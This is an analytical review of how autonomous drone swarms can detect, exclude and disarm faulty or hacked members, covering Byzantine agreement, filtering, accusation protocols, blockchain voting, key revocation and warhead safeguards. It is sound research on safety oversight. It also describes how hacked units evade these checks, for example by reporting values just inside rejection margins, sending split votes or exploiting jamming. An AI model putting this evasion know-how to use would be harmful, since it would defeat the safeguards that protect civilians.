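Repeating the check raises the chance that a healthy drone will be flagged as faulty. Their robots reached a new verdict every ten seconds, which would mean 60 verdicts in a ten-minute flight. If each verdict had an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, about 70 percent of healthy drones would receive at least one false alarm. The errors would probably cluster on a few drones in unusual situations, though, so fewer would be affected.

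One observer's alarm is therefore a reason to check further, for example by requesting attestation or a report from a drone with a better view. Combining several observers can reduce false alarms if they do not all make the same mistake. It may also be reasonable to make a flagged drone hold its fire for a few seconds, even when the alarm is probably false, because a short delay usually does much less harm than an attack on a hospital. Destroying the drone on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

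### Why an unlawful attack can look normal

None of the robots in these studies carried a weapon, and most existed only in a simulator. The main gap between this research and the proposal is that the methods studied detect odd movement or faulty sensing, whereas a drone that is about to break a moral rule may have working motors and fly perfectly straight. Better hardware tests would not close this gap. All six features in the 2017 study could have the same values whether a drone was heading for a hospital or an ammunition depot. The same limitation appeared in the foraging study, where the group almost never detected a fault that left the robot's movements unchanged.

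When a drone attacks by flying into its target, its movement gives some warning. If the hospital is on the observers' maps, they can project the drone's course and calculate whether it will enter the 500-meter margin around the building. This is probably the most practical check for the hospital example, since it needs only position and speed. A drone that starts a kilometer away and flies at 20 meters per second reaches the margin after 25 seconds and the building 25 seconds later. But drones on lawful missions will sometimes point toward a hospital, so early alarms will often be false, while waiting leaves less time to act. A drone that fires a missile or a gun may not fly toward its target.

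Other rules require information that observers may not have. An observer checking distinction has to know which object the drone has chosen and see it clearly enough to identify it. Checking proportionality also requires estimates of the number of civilians nearby and the target's military value. The attacking drone may have received newer orders than the observer, so a disagreement between the two does not show which is wrong.

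Drones could share some of this information before attacking. Millard describes a method by Khadidos and colleagues in which each robot broadcasts its sensor readings and motor speeds. Its neighbors run the readings through their own copies of the control program and check that the speeds match. Designers could adapt this method to the ethical governor. A drone would announce its target and the assertions behind its decision, and its neighbors would rerun the tests to detect whether the governor had approved an attack that its rules forbid. They could also check whether the drone's course matches its announced target, which is much easier than judging whether the attack is lawful.

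Millard notes that a robot with a broken sensor passes the original method's check, because its control program responds correctly to the wrong readings. A drone that has mistaken an ambulance for a truck would pass for the same reason, and a hacked drone could invent whatever evidence the rules require. Only a neighbor with its own view of the target could contradict either drone. The drones would also need radio contact to share their announcements.

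Methods that define normal behavior as what most drones do can flag the one drone that is following the rules. For example, if a faulty map sends eleven drones toward a hospital and the twelfth turns away, these methods would treat the twelfth as the outlier.

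## Agreeing on which unit to exclude

A group can make alarms far more reliable by combining several observers. Take the earlier example of 100 drones with one compromised, where a single observer catches 95 percent of bad units and wrongly flags 2 percent of healthy ones. Suppose that five drones now watch each unit, and the group excludes it only if at least three of the five raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the chance of wrongly excluding a healthy drone in one check is

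10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or about 0.008 percent. The same calculation for a bad drone gives a 99.9 percent chance of catching it. About 99 percent of exclusions would then be correct, compared with 32 percent of alarms from a single observer. Over the 60 checks of a ten-minute flight, a healthy drone's risk of wrongful exclusion would fall from about 70 percent to about 0.5 percent.

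Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose half of the false alarms come from situations that fool every observer, such as a drone flying around a radio mast that is missing from all their maps. Then the rate of wrongful exclusions cannot fall below 1 percent, however many drones vote. Drones that run the same recognition software are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

Some of the observers may also be compromised. If they always vote to exclude healthy drones and to keep bad ones, the rates change as follows:

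| Compromised observers among the five | Healthy drones wrongly flagged | Bad drones caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.23% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |

With two compromised observers, the vote is already worse than one healthy observer working alone.

This table applies only if every drone counts the same votes. A hacked drone can send "exclude" to half the group and "keep" to the other half. If the vote is close, some drones will ignore the suspect while others still act on its messages, and the group will no longer have a common list of members.

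### Why three units are not enough

Lamport, Shostak and Pease named this difficulty in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* in 1982. They imagined a general who sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the general, may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants carry out the same order and that, if the general is loyal, it is the order the general sent.

Three drones cannot meet both conditions if one of them is Byzantine. Suppose drone A leads, and it orders B and C either to continue or to turn back. B and C can compare what they received. Consider two cases:

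- A is healthy and sends "continue" to both. C is Byzantine and tells B that A sent "turn back". B must continue, because a healthy leader ordered it to.
- A is Byzantine and sends "continue" to B but "turn back" to C. C is healthy and correctly tells B that its order was "turn back".

B receives exactly the same messages in both cases, so it has to continue in both. By the same reasoning, C has to turn back whenever A tells it to. So in the second case B continues and C turns back, although both are healthy. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often go wrong in this field. They rely on an earlier paper by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, for the rigorous proof.

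Voting has the same problem, because a drone that votes sends a value to all the others, and they need to agree on what it sent.

In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 units to tolerate *f* Byzantine ones. To see why, suppose 3*f* units were enough. Three computers could then each simulate *f* of those units. One Byzantine computer would corrupt at most *f* of the simulated units, so the three computers could reach agreement, which is impossible when one of the three is Byzantine. A group of twelve drones can therefore tolerate three Byzantine members, and it would need a thirteenth drone to tolerate four.

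Four drones can handle one Byzantine member with a simple procedure. The leader A sends its order to B, C and D. Each of them tells the other two what it received and then follows the majority of the three values it has. If D is Byzantine, B has two correct copies of the order and one false one. If A is Byzantine and sends conflicting orders, B, C and D are all healthy, so they exchange the same three values and reach the same result.

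Each additional Byzantine unit requires another round of relaying, for *f* + 1 rounds in total. With twelve drones and *f* = 3, the last round alone can take 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 = 7,920 messages to settle one drone's vote, though the drones could combine many of them.

### What signatures change

If every drone signs its messages, C can no longer forge an order from A. When A sends conflicting orders, B and C can compare them, and A's signature on both proves that A is Byzantine. Three drones are then enough to tolerate one Byzantine member. Lamport and colleagues proved that with signatures, healthy units can agree on what each sender sent no matter how many of the others are Byzantine.

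A majority vote still fails if Byzantine drones cast most of the votes. A group that decides by vote therefore needs 2*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* Byzantine ones. Lamport's later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues gives the same figure for signed messages. Twelve drones could then tolerate five Byzantine members instead of three. A drone whose key an enemy has stolen also counts as Byzantine, even if its software works correctly.

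Both versions need reliable timing. To set a cutoff for waiting for a message, the drones need a maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree. If each round takes one second, tolerating three Byzantine drones takes four seconds, during which a suspect flying at 20 meters per second covers 80 meters. Jamming may make the delay unpredictable. Without signatures, a failed radio link counts against the limit on faulty units just as a Byzantine unit does, so an enemy could reach that limit without hacking any drones. With signatures, a message can take another route, as long as the healthy drones can still reach one another through healthy drones.

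The units can also agree on a false report. Lamport and colleagues note that a broken sensor may supply a meaningless value, and that their method ensures only that all healthy units use the same value. If a drone mistakes an ambulance for an armored truck, the others will agree that it reported a truck.

### Filtering out extreme reports

Drones can agree on a number, such as a suspect's distance from the hospital, with fewer messages. Each drone repeatedly replaces its estimate with an average of its neighbors' estimates until the group has nearly the same value. One Byzantine drone that keeps broadcasting a false number can pull this average to any value. Filtering prevents this by discarding the *F* highest and *F* lowest reports before averaging, where *F* is the number of Byzantine units the designers expect.

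Suppose a drone receives distances of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 2,000 meters. The plain average is 796 meters, which would put the suspect well outside the 500-meter margin. With *F* = 1, the drone drops 480 and 2,000 and averages the rest to get 500 meters. If no more than *F* units are Byzantine and the network has enough links, the result always lies within the range of the healthy drones' original estimates.

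The main obstacle is the number of links the network needs. It must be (2*F* + 1)-connected, meaning that it stays connected after losing any 2*F* units, so every drone needs radio contact with at least 2*F* + 1 others. In a group of twelve, tolerating three Byzantine drones requires each drone to have radio contact with at least seven others. Tolerating five requires eleven, so every drone would need radio contact with all the others.

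Filtering also removes correct reports that differ from the rest. At least *F* + 1 healthy drones must observe a change independently before the group's estimate can reflect it, so a drone with the only view of an ambulance could not influence the estimate. Filtering never identifies the bad unit, which stays in the group and keeps sending false numbers.

In *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023), Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues simulated 200 healthy robots following a moving target while 100 Byzantine robots broadcast false positions for it. With *F* set to 100, information about the target's movements could not spread. With *F* set to 15, some of the robots followed the target, but the false reports continued to have an influence throughout.

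### The accusation protocol

Wardega and colleagues propose an alternative that does produce a list of units to exclude. It works like this:

1. Each robot compares the reports it receives with its own observations. If a report cannot be true, the robot signs an accusation against the sender.
2. Healthy robots pass on every accusation, so that all of them eventually have the same set.
3. Each robot draws a graph in which the robots are points and every accusation is a line between two of them.
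4. Each robot computes a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of lines in which no robot appears twice.
5. It blocks both robots in every matched pair, the accuser as well as the accused.

The rules for accusing depend on the task. In the target-tracking simulation, a robot accuses the sender of a report if it arrived faster than the network could have carried it, or if the robot should have seen the target at the reported place and did not. It also accuses the sender if it sees the target somewhere the target could not have reached in time from the reported place, or if two reports from the same sender imply an impossible speed.

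The protocol blocks both the accuser and the accused because the other robots cannot tell which of the two is Byzantine. If healthy robots never accuse one another, every accusation involves at least one Byzantine robot, as accuser or accused. No robot appears in two matched pairs, so each pair contains a different Byzantine robot. With *f* Byzantine robots there can be at most *f* pairs, so the protocol blocks at most *f* healthy robots.

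The matching is certain to include every Byzantine robot if the accusations connect every group of *k* Byzantine robots to at least *k* healthy ones. One healthy accuser is therefore not enough to remove two Byzantine robots. When this condition holds, the protocol blocks exactly as many healthy robots as Byzantine ones.

Wardega and colleagues illustrate this with seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, looking for a target. Robots 1 and 6 are Byzantine and report false positions. Robot 3 can see the target, so it accuses both of them. Robot 0 drives to the place robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses robot 1. Robot 5 does the same with robot 6. The graph now has four lines: 3–1, 3–6, 0–1 and 5–6.

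No matching can contain more than two of these lines. All the robots run the same algorithm, which selects 3–6 and 0–1, so they block robots 0, 1, 3 and 6. This blocks both bad robots but also two healthy ones, including robot 3, the only robot that had seen the target. The group still trusts robots 2, 4 and 5. Robots 0 and 3 continue to follow the target and relay messages, but the others ignore what they report about it.

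Robots 1 and 6, which have two accusers each in the graph, could be the Byzantine ones. But the same accusations would appear if robots 0, 3 and 5 were Byzantine and falsely accusing 1 and 6, and four of the seven robots would still be healthy. If the group knew that at most two robots were Byzantine, only the first explanation would be possible, but the protocol sets no such limit.

This drawback is acceptable when blocking a robot means ignoring its reports. In a group of twelve drones with three Byzantine members, the protocol could block six, but the three healthy drones among them could still fly, relay messages and apply their own rules. If blocking meant disabling, an enemy who had hacked three drones would also disable three it had not hacked. The Byzantine drones could choose which healthy drones to disable by accusing them first. A network that uses this protocol therefore needs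 much stronger evidence to disable a unit than to ignore its reports.

In simulation, the protocol tolerated far more Byzantine robots than filtering did. In the test with 300 robots, every healthy robot had blocked all 100 Byzantine ones within about 400 time steps, and the group then tracked the target with almost no error. Blocking that many also meant blocking 100 of the 200 healthy robots. Results were similar when robots had to synchronize their clocks (45 Byzantine robots among 145) and when they had to work out their own positions (50 among 170). The protocol needs only (*F* + 1)-connectivity, and a report from one healthy observer can reach the whole group if nobody has blocked that observer.

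### What if healthy units accuse one another?

All these guarantees depend on healthy robots never accusing each other. That assumption is reasonable in a simulator, where every robot measures its position exactly. A real drone may have a position error of several meters, a slow clock or a dirty lens, and could conclude that another drone's correct report was impossible.

Even a low rate of false alarms could block most of a healthy group. Suppose twelve healthy drones all check one another, with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm per check. One round involves 132 checks and produces between two and three false accusations on average, each of which can block two healthy drones. These accusations accumulate because the protocol has no step for withdrawing them. After ten rounds, about a third of all pairs of drones would have an accusation between them, and the matching would probably cover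 nearly the whole group.

Designers could let accusations expire, or count one only if three of five observers sign it. The second option would lower the error rate to about 0.008 percent under the same assumptions as before. But a drone with the only view of an ambulance would then lose the ability to expose a false report by itself, which was the protocol's main advantage over filtering. Wardega and colleagues list unreliable accusations as a subject for future work.

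The protocol also assumes that a trusted authority gave every robot its identity before deployment and that no robots join later. Otherwise one attacker could create many false identities and make accusations from each of them.

### Making false reports expensive

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tested a different approach on real robots, in which a robot that sends false reports gradually loses the ability to send any. The robots kept a blockchain, a ledger that every robot copies. Each block of entries contains a fingerprint of the previous block, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. The ledger held a smart contract, a program that all the robots run in the same way.

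The robots had to estimate what share of the floor tiles in their arena were white. The correct answer was 25 percent. The contract worked as follows:

1. It pays every robot 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so these payments become rarer over time.
2. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
3. Once the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it discards those that are too far from the group's current estimate and averages the rest.
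4. Each robot whose estimate it accepted gets its 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens from the discarded estimates. If the contract rejects 3 estimates out of 16, each of the other 13 robots gains about 9.2 tokens.

A robot that keeps submitting outliers soon runs out of tokens. The group never votes on whether the robot is bad and does not need to determine why its reports are wrong.

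In runs with 24 real robots, up to 9 of them always reported that no tiles were white. The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when all the robots were healthy. When a quarter of the robots were bad, the error was below 2.1 points, while a plain average of all reports was off by more than 6.5. The error in simulated swarms of up to 120 robots also stayed within 3 points. Each setting had only five runs with real robots, but the results closely matched the simulations.

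The method sometimes penalized healthy robots. In one long simulation, two healthy robots submitted poor estimates before they had seen much of the floor. They lost their tokens and earned far less than the other healthy robots for the rest of the run. This is a mild form of false exclusion, since they could still report occasionally.

Some features of the experiment would not carry over to drones. The floor never changed, so a report far from the average was very likely wrong, but in a battle it may be the only correct one. The ledger adds at most one block every 15 seconds, and a drone can fly 300 meters in that time. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls more than half the robots can corrupt the ledger. A hacked drone could also earn tokens with correct reports and send a false one only when it would matter.

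### A swarm that votes out its members

Zakir, Pacheco and other members of the same research group have since built a swarm that robots can join during a mission. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, describe how it works. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group whose rules run as a program on a blockchain. In this case the rules determine who may vote and when the group removes a member:

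1. About every eight minutes, each robot examines the others' recent estimates. It may propose a vote if it finds something suspicious.
2. The contract opens a vote once half of the eligible robots, and at least five, have proposed one.
3. Each eligible robot submits a list of the robots it considers bad.
4. After five more blocks, the contract removes every robot that is on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes.
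5. The others then stop interacting with the removed robots and ignore their information.

New robots may vote only after they have contributed a set number of valid estimates, which was 1 or 10 in the experiments. Each robot can keep its method of choosing suspects private, so an attacker cannot read the threshold in the contract and stay below it.

The robots again had to estimate the share of white tiles. Naive bad robots always reported zero. Evasive bad robots reported 9 percentage points below the group's average, with a little random noise, to stay just inside the 10-point margin that Zakir and colleagues give for the earlier system. (The 2023 article gives the margin as 20 points, but that is hard to reconcile with its results. If 9 of 24 robots report zero, the first average is about 16 percent, so they would fall within a 20-point margin and would not be rejected.) When bad robots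 could vote, they named the healthy robots whose estimates were closest to the average.

Zakir and colleagues ran three experiments in simulation, each starting with 12 robots and repeated ten times per setting.

In the first, 4 of the 12 robots were bad at the start, and each removal brought in three new robots, each with a 50 percent chance of being bad. With the longer probation, the swarm removed at least as large a share of the bad robots and a smaller share of the healthy ones. With evasive robots, the swarm removed more healthy robots by mistake under both probation rules, and about a third of its members remained bad, but the estimate still stayed within 5 points of the correct value.

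The second experiment tested an attempted takeover, in which all 12 original robots were healthy and every newcomer was bad. Under the longer probation, bad robots at one point made up as much as 80 percent of the swarm, but most of them could not vote yet. The original robots removed enough of them to bring the share below 33 percent by the end. Under the shorter probation, newcomers gained votes almost immediately and helped vote out the healthy robots, and the share of bad robots reached 100 percent in some runs. Only original robots could add blocks to the ledger, so removing them could also stop the voting.

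In the third experiment, the swarm grew from 12 robots to nearly twice that number, and each newcomer had a 50 percent chance of being bad. The longer probation again worked better and removed almost all the evasive robots, but the swarm also removed many healthy ones. This was partly because the robots treated three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, and the healthy robots' estimates became nearly identical as they approached the correct answer. Drones that all observe the same hospital would have this problem from the start.

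Zakir and colleagues ran the takeover experiment with real robots once for each of the four combinations of probation rule and bad behavior. They began each run with eight robots and allowed no more than 24. The numbers of robots changed in roughly the same way as in the simulations, which shows that the system runs on physical machines. Four runs are too few to measure how often the system removes the wrong robot.

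Probation should be useful to a military network that receives reinforcements during a mission. It doesn't protect against an enemy who hacks an original member, or who lets a hacked newcomer behave well until it can vote. The procedure is also too slow for the hospital example, because five blocks take at least 75 seconds and the drone arrives after 50.

### Revoking a unit's credentials

A group can also exclude a drone by revoking its credentials, the secret keys that prove its messages come from a member. The other drones delete the keys they share with it or blacklist it. Armies need this option for lost equipment as well as hacked equipment. Jormakka points out in *Revocation of User Certificates in a Military Ad Hoc Network* that when a soldier's device goes missing, the enemy often has the soldier too, so a separate key in the soldier's pocket offers little security.

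*New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) compares three ways of deciding whether to revoke a unit in a network of cheap wireless devices, such as sensors scattered over a battlefield.

The most familiar way to agree on which unit to exclude is by voting. Each device has certain others that may vote against it, and the network revokes the device's keys once *k* of them have done so. This takes at least *k* + 1 broadcasts, and every device has to store data for casting and checking votes. A hacked device can avoid removal by misbehaving in front of no more than *k* − 1 others. An enemy who controls *k* devices in one area can vote out every healthy device there.

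Re-election reverses the vote, so each device needs regular approval to stay. For each device, the network's owner creates an access token for every time period, splits it into shares, and gives them to the device's neighbors. Any *k* shares are enough to reconstruct the token. A neighbor that no longer trusts the device deletes its shares, and a device that cannot collect *k* shares drops out when the period ends. In a simpler version, every device periodically broadcasts a list of the neighbors it trusts, and each recipient applies its own standard to those lists.

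Re-election needs less storage than voting against suspects, but it creates constant traffic even when nothing is wrong. It also removes healthy drones that jamming has cut off from their neighbors. A bad drone keeps its access until the current period ends, so periods would have to last only a few seconds to help in the hospital example.

*Suicide for the Common Good* (Clulow and Moore, 2006) introduced the most radical scheme, in which a device must give up its own place in the network to exclude another. A device that detects misbehavior broadcasts a signed message naming both itself and the suspect, and the rest of the network then ignores both. One witness and one message are enough, so the scheme is fast and works even if the devices keep moving. A hacked device can also make a false accusation, but only one, because the network then ignores it too.

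With self-sacrifice, each hacked drone can remove only one healthy drone, so four can remove four and five can remove five. Voting has no such limit once the hacked drones have enough votes. If revocation takes five votes in a group of twelve drones, four hacked drones cannot remove any others by themselves, but five can remove all seven others. The accusation protocol also excludes one accuser for each drone it removes, but healthy accusers do not decide whether an accusation is worth their own exclusion.

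Clulow and Moore say that self-sacrifice makes sense only if removing a bad device is worth more than keeping a healthy one, and if the devices have a common interest, as they do when one army owns them all. Healthy devices must also rarely accuse one another. At the single observer's error rates in the 100-drone example, there would be about two false alarms for each true one. The network would lose two healthy drones to every false alarm and one to every true alarm, or about five for each bad drone removed. Moore and colleagues suggest that a device could add up its suspicions over time and act only when the total passes a threshold.

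An enemy could also sacrifice a cheap hacked drone to remove the group's leader. Clulow and Moore mention a rule that several devices must give up their places to remove one, which could protect a more valuable unit. A hacked drone might instead misbehave in front of many others at once, so that several sacrifice themselves. To prevent this, each witness can wait a random time before acting, and the network can accept only the earliest note. However, if jamming has split the network, one hacked drone can still cause the loss of a healthy drone in every part. Moore and colleagues propose reinstating all but the first accuser once the parts reconnect.

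The network can exclude a drone without a vote or sacrifice when any other drone can verify the evidence against it. For example, if a drone has signed two conflicting orders, the others can check the signatures. But a drone that fails to pass on a warning leaves no such proof, because jamming could have stopped the message.

The choice also depends on how long the drones stay together. In *Revocation games in ephemeral networks*, Raya, Manshaei and colleagues (2008) used game theory to study devices that meet only briefly. They argue that reputations are hard to build in such networks and that local revocation is faster and more efficient. Drones from different groups that cross paths for a few seconds would have the same difficulty building reputations, while a group that trains and flies together could build a longer record.

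### The methods compared

Only the token economy and the voting swarm have run on physical robots, and none of the tests described here involved weapons.

| Method | What it assumes | What it tolerates | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five observers | Independent errors, and the same votes reach everyone | One hostile observer with little loss of accuracy | Five drones must watch each unit |
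| Agreement with unsigned messages | Known delays and synchronized clocks | *f* Byzantine units among 3*f* + 1 | *f* + 1 rounds and possibly thousands of messages |
| Majority vote with signed messages | As above, and nobody can forge a healthy unit's signature | *f* Byzantine units among 2*f* + 1 | *f* + 1 rounds, plus signing and checking |
| Filtering | A limit *F* set in advance and a (2*F* + 1)-connected network | Up to *F* Byzantine units | Ignores lone correct reports and never identifies the bad unit |
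| Accusation protocol | Healthy units never accuse one another, and membership is fixed | Up to half the units, if enough healthy ones make accusations | Blocks one healthy unit for each Byzantine one |
| Token economy | Reports near the average are correct, and membership is fixed | A minority of bad units (tested up to 37.5%) | At least 15 seconds per block, and some healthy units lose influence |
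| Voting swarm with probation | Healthy original members outvote the bad ones | Even a bad majority for a time, while most of it cannot vote | Minutes per decision, and wrongful removals |
| Vote to revoke credentials | Few bad units in any one area | Fewer than *k* bad voters | At least *k* + 1 broadcasts per removal, and much storage |
| Re-election | Regular contact with *k* neighbors | Bad units that cannot collect *k* approvals | Constant traffic, and healthy units drop out if jamming cuts them off |
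| Self-sacrifice | One owner, few false alarms and a connected network | Any number of bad units, each of which can remove one healthy unit | One broadcast and one healthy unit per removal |

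## Disabling the unit, and who may order it

A drone is still armed after the network excludes it. The network can try to remove the drone's ability to use force in several ways, but only some of them work if the drone does not obey commands.

### The options

| Option | Must the bad unit cooperate? | Speed | Can the network undo it? | Danger to people below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore its messages | No | Immediate | Yes | The unit can still attack |
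| Revoke its keys | No | As fast as the notice spreads | Only with new keys, which are hard to issue in flight | The unit can still attack, and a healthy one no longer receives warnings |
| Withhold permission to fire | Yes, unless separate hardware enforces it | When the current permission expires | Yes | Low, but a drone that is itself the munition can still crash into people |
| Send it home or land it | Yes | Tens of seconds to minutes | Usually | It may come down in a crowd with a live warhead |
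| Neutralize its warhead | No, if the safety device works without the main computer | Seconds or less | Depends on the design | The drone may still crash, and its explosive ends up on the ground |
| Block it physically | No | As long as another drone takes to reach it | No, if they collide | Both drones may fall |
| Destroy it | No, if another unit does it | Seconds, once a weapon is in range | No | Debris, a possible explosion and stray shots |

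An order to land works on many faulty drones. One with a cracked lens will normally obey, but a hacked drone can ignore the order, and a drone whose program has frozen can't carry it out.

Engineers can avoid this problem by reversing the default. The neighbors regularly send signed permissions, and a small device keeps the warhead disarmed unless fresh ones arrive. A hacked computer that ignores stop commands still cannot forge its neighbors' signatures. To disarm a suspect unit, the neighbors stop renewing its permission. This applies the idea behind re-election to the warhead instead of the radio keys, and it works only if the intruder has not also altered the device.

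But healthy drones will sometimes lose permission by accident. Suppose the device needs messages from three of five neighbors every ten seconds to renew its permission, and each message independently arrives 90 percent of the time. Each renewal then succeeds 99.1 percent of the time, but about 40 percent of healthy drones will miss at least one of the 60 renewals in a ten-minute flight. This does little damage if the drone only holds its fire until the next successful renewal. If a missed renewal permanently disarmed the warhead, the network would lose about two-fifths of its weapons without any enemy action.

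A drone whose motors are shut down can still hit the hospital as it falls. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, notes that most current drones fall or drift off course when they lose their operator's signal. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power 100 meters up while flying at 20 meters per second takes about 4.5 seconds to reach the ground and travels about 90 meters forward. If the network cuts the motors closer to the hospital than that, the drone may land on the roof. If the network disables only the warhead, the drone can still fly into the building. The impact could kill someone but is much less dangerous than an explosion.

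Blocking a drone requires another drone in the right place. If both have the same top speed, a pursuer that starts directly behind never catches up. Destroying a drone is a use of force, so the attacker's ethical governor would have to account for the people underneath. A rule against firing on friendly units would prevent the attack unless it included an exception.

None of these options helps much if the error lies in the software that assigns targets. Bondar and Mande argue that such software should itself count as an autonomous weapon system, because it can select targets and direct drones to attack them. If the software has misclassified the hospital as a barracks, it may send another drone after the network disarms the first.

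### When disabling is justified

Let *p* be the probability that a suspect is bad, *H* the harm it will do if it stays active, and *L* the loss if the network disables a healthy unit. Leaving the suspect alone has an expected cost of *pH*, while disabling it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. The network should disable it if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

When a single observer raised the alarm in the 100-drone example, *p* was 0.32, so disabling the unit is right if *H* is more than about 2.1 times *L* (0.68/0.32). After a vote by three of five independent observers, *p* is about 0.99, and disabling is right even if *H* is just over 1 percent of *L*.

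The rule can lead to too many shutdowns if designers choose *H* carelessly. If they always use the harm of a destroyed hospital, *H* might be 1,000 times *L*, and the network would disable any drone with a 0.1 percent chance of being bad. But most bad drones are not heading for a hospital, so *H* should reflect the harm that the drone in question could do from its position. *L* also changes during a mission, because losing the sixth drone of twelve probably matters more than losing the first.

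The rule also assumes that disabling always works and endangers nobody. Let *s* be the probability that an option stops a bad unit, and *D* the expected harm the option does to people below. The condition becomes

*spH* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *D*, or *p* > (*L* + *D*) / (*sH* + *L*).

Each option has its own *s*, *L* and *D*, so each needs its own threshold. The numbers below are invented to show the effect and assume *H* = 100. The net benefit compared with doing nothing is *spH* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *D*.

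| Option | *s* | *L* | *D* | Threshold for *p* | Net benefit at *p* = 0.32 | Net benefit at *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold permission for a few seconds | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2% | 15.3 | 49.5 |
| Land it | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 30% | 1.4 | 48.3 |
| Neutralize the warhead permanently | 0.9 | 50 | 1 | 36% | −6.2 | 87.6 |
| Destroy it | 0.9 | 60 | 20 | 53% | −32.0 | 68.5 |

With evidence from only one observer, the best choice here is to make the drone hold its fire while others check it. After the vote, the best choice is to neutralize the warhead. Destroying the drone would also be better than doing nothing, but it adds danger on the ground and stops no more bad drones than neutralizing the warhead does. If the network used the 53 percent threshold for every action, a suspect with a 50 percent chance of being bad would remain free to fire.

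In the hospital example, the neighbors could withhold permission at the first alarm, vote over the next few seconds, and neutralize the warhead before the drone reached the 500-meter margin at 25 seconds. Withholding permission from a drone that attacks by flying into its target helps only if the permission also controls the warhead.

### Mines, rockets and a paper design

Land mines that disable themselves have existed for decades. The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires that no more than 10 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10 percent fail to self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail in at most 1 percent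 of the remaining mines.

American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that one clearance contractor, working in one of seven sectors of Kuwait, had found 1,977 that failed to self-destruct. That is 1.7 percent of all the mines used, so the overall failure rate was probably higher, though it may still have been within the 10 percent that the later treaty allows. Dead batteries may have made many of these mines harmless, but clearance workers could not safely assume so.

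A battery that runs down can disable a weapon without a vote, radio link or working software, so it is a good backup against hacking. But it is too slow to stop an attack in progress. If a drone's firing circuit lost power shortly after the planned end of its mission, the drone would be less dangerous to a farmer who found it the next morning, but it could still attack a hospital during the flight.

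Rockets have a faster mechanism. Launch ranges require a way to end the flight of a rocket that strays toward populated areas. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground sent the command. Since 2017, SpaceX's Falcon 9 has used an automatic system, in which dedicated onboard computers compare the rocket's position and speed with limits that people set before launch. If the rocket exceeds a limit, the system ends the flight without waiting for a radio message. A drone could carry a similar independent device that makes its warhead safe whenever it enters a forbidden zone.

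Two launches show how such systems go wrong. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron because ground equipment had stopped receiving its data properly. The company traced the fault to a contractor's misconfigured equipment and concluded that the rocket had been healthy, so having people in charge did not prevent a wrongful shutdown. In April 2023, the automatic system on SpaceX's Starship set off its charges, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. A drone flying at 20 meters per second would cover 800 meters in that time, so the network must confirm that a suspect drone's weapon is disabled rather than assume the command worked. Launch operators also keep people out of the area where debris is likely to fall, which nobody can do for a drone over a town.

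The precedent closest to the proposal exists only on paper. Musandu (2014), by an independent researcher in Nairobi, describes a safety switch for lethal autonomous weapons. Each time the weapon senses a target, it creates a record of the target, the time and its own condition. The record triggers one of 14 rules, several of which cancel attacks. For example, the weapon aborts if a "man planting a road-side bomb" turns out to be a toddler playing marbles, if it finds errors in the record, or if a ceasefire takes effect. Three other rules disable the weapon:

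- Rule 5 neutralizes its weapons if it can no longer move or if noncombatants or non-hostile people capture it.
- Rule 6 destroys it if it can no longer move.
- Rule 7 destroys it if hostile forces capture it.

Rules 5 and 6 conflict because a weapon that can no longer move triggers both. Under the protocol, when a record triggers more than one rule, the command module waits for a new record and cancels any action the weapon has not yet carried out. A stranded weapon would therefore remain armed and intact, and its next record would probably cause the same conflict. Ranking the rules would fix this. Disarming should come first, since self-destruction could injure people nearby and the weapon can still self-destruct later if hostile forces arrive.

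All 14 rules run on the weapon itself. The weapons can exchange records and hand over tasks, but no rule lets one disarm another. The design would therefore help if a weapon broke a wheel, but not if its computer were hacked, although Musandu did anticipate that tampering or deception could cause an attack.

### Who decides when the link is down

If only a person may disable a drone, an enemy can keep a hacked one active by jamming the operator's link. Letting the drones disable each other removes this weakness, but they may all make the same mistake, and they lack information that a commander may have, such as that a drone turning toward a hospital is delivering blood.

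The number of alarms also limits what a person can do. In the 100-drone example, if one observer checks each drone every ten seconds, there are about 12 false alarms a minute, or one every five seconds, which is too many for any operator to investigate. If three of five observers must agree and their errors are independent, the operator gets a false alarm about once every 20 minutes. The drones can therefore filter alarms by requiring agreement, even if a person makes the final decision.

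It therefore makes sense to let the drones take reversible steps, such as stopping a suspect drone from firing, and to leave permanent steps to people while the communication link works. For times when the link is down, the commander would decide before launch which permanent steps the group may take, in which areas and on how much evidence. Neutralizing a warhead is the best permanent step to delegate, because a mistake usually wastes only a weapon. Destroying a drone is a poor choice for delegation, at least over a town.

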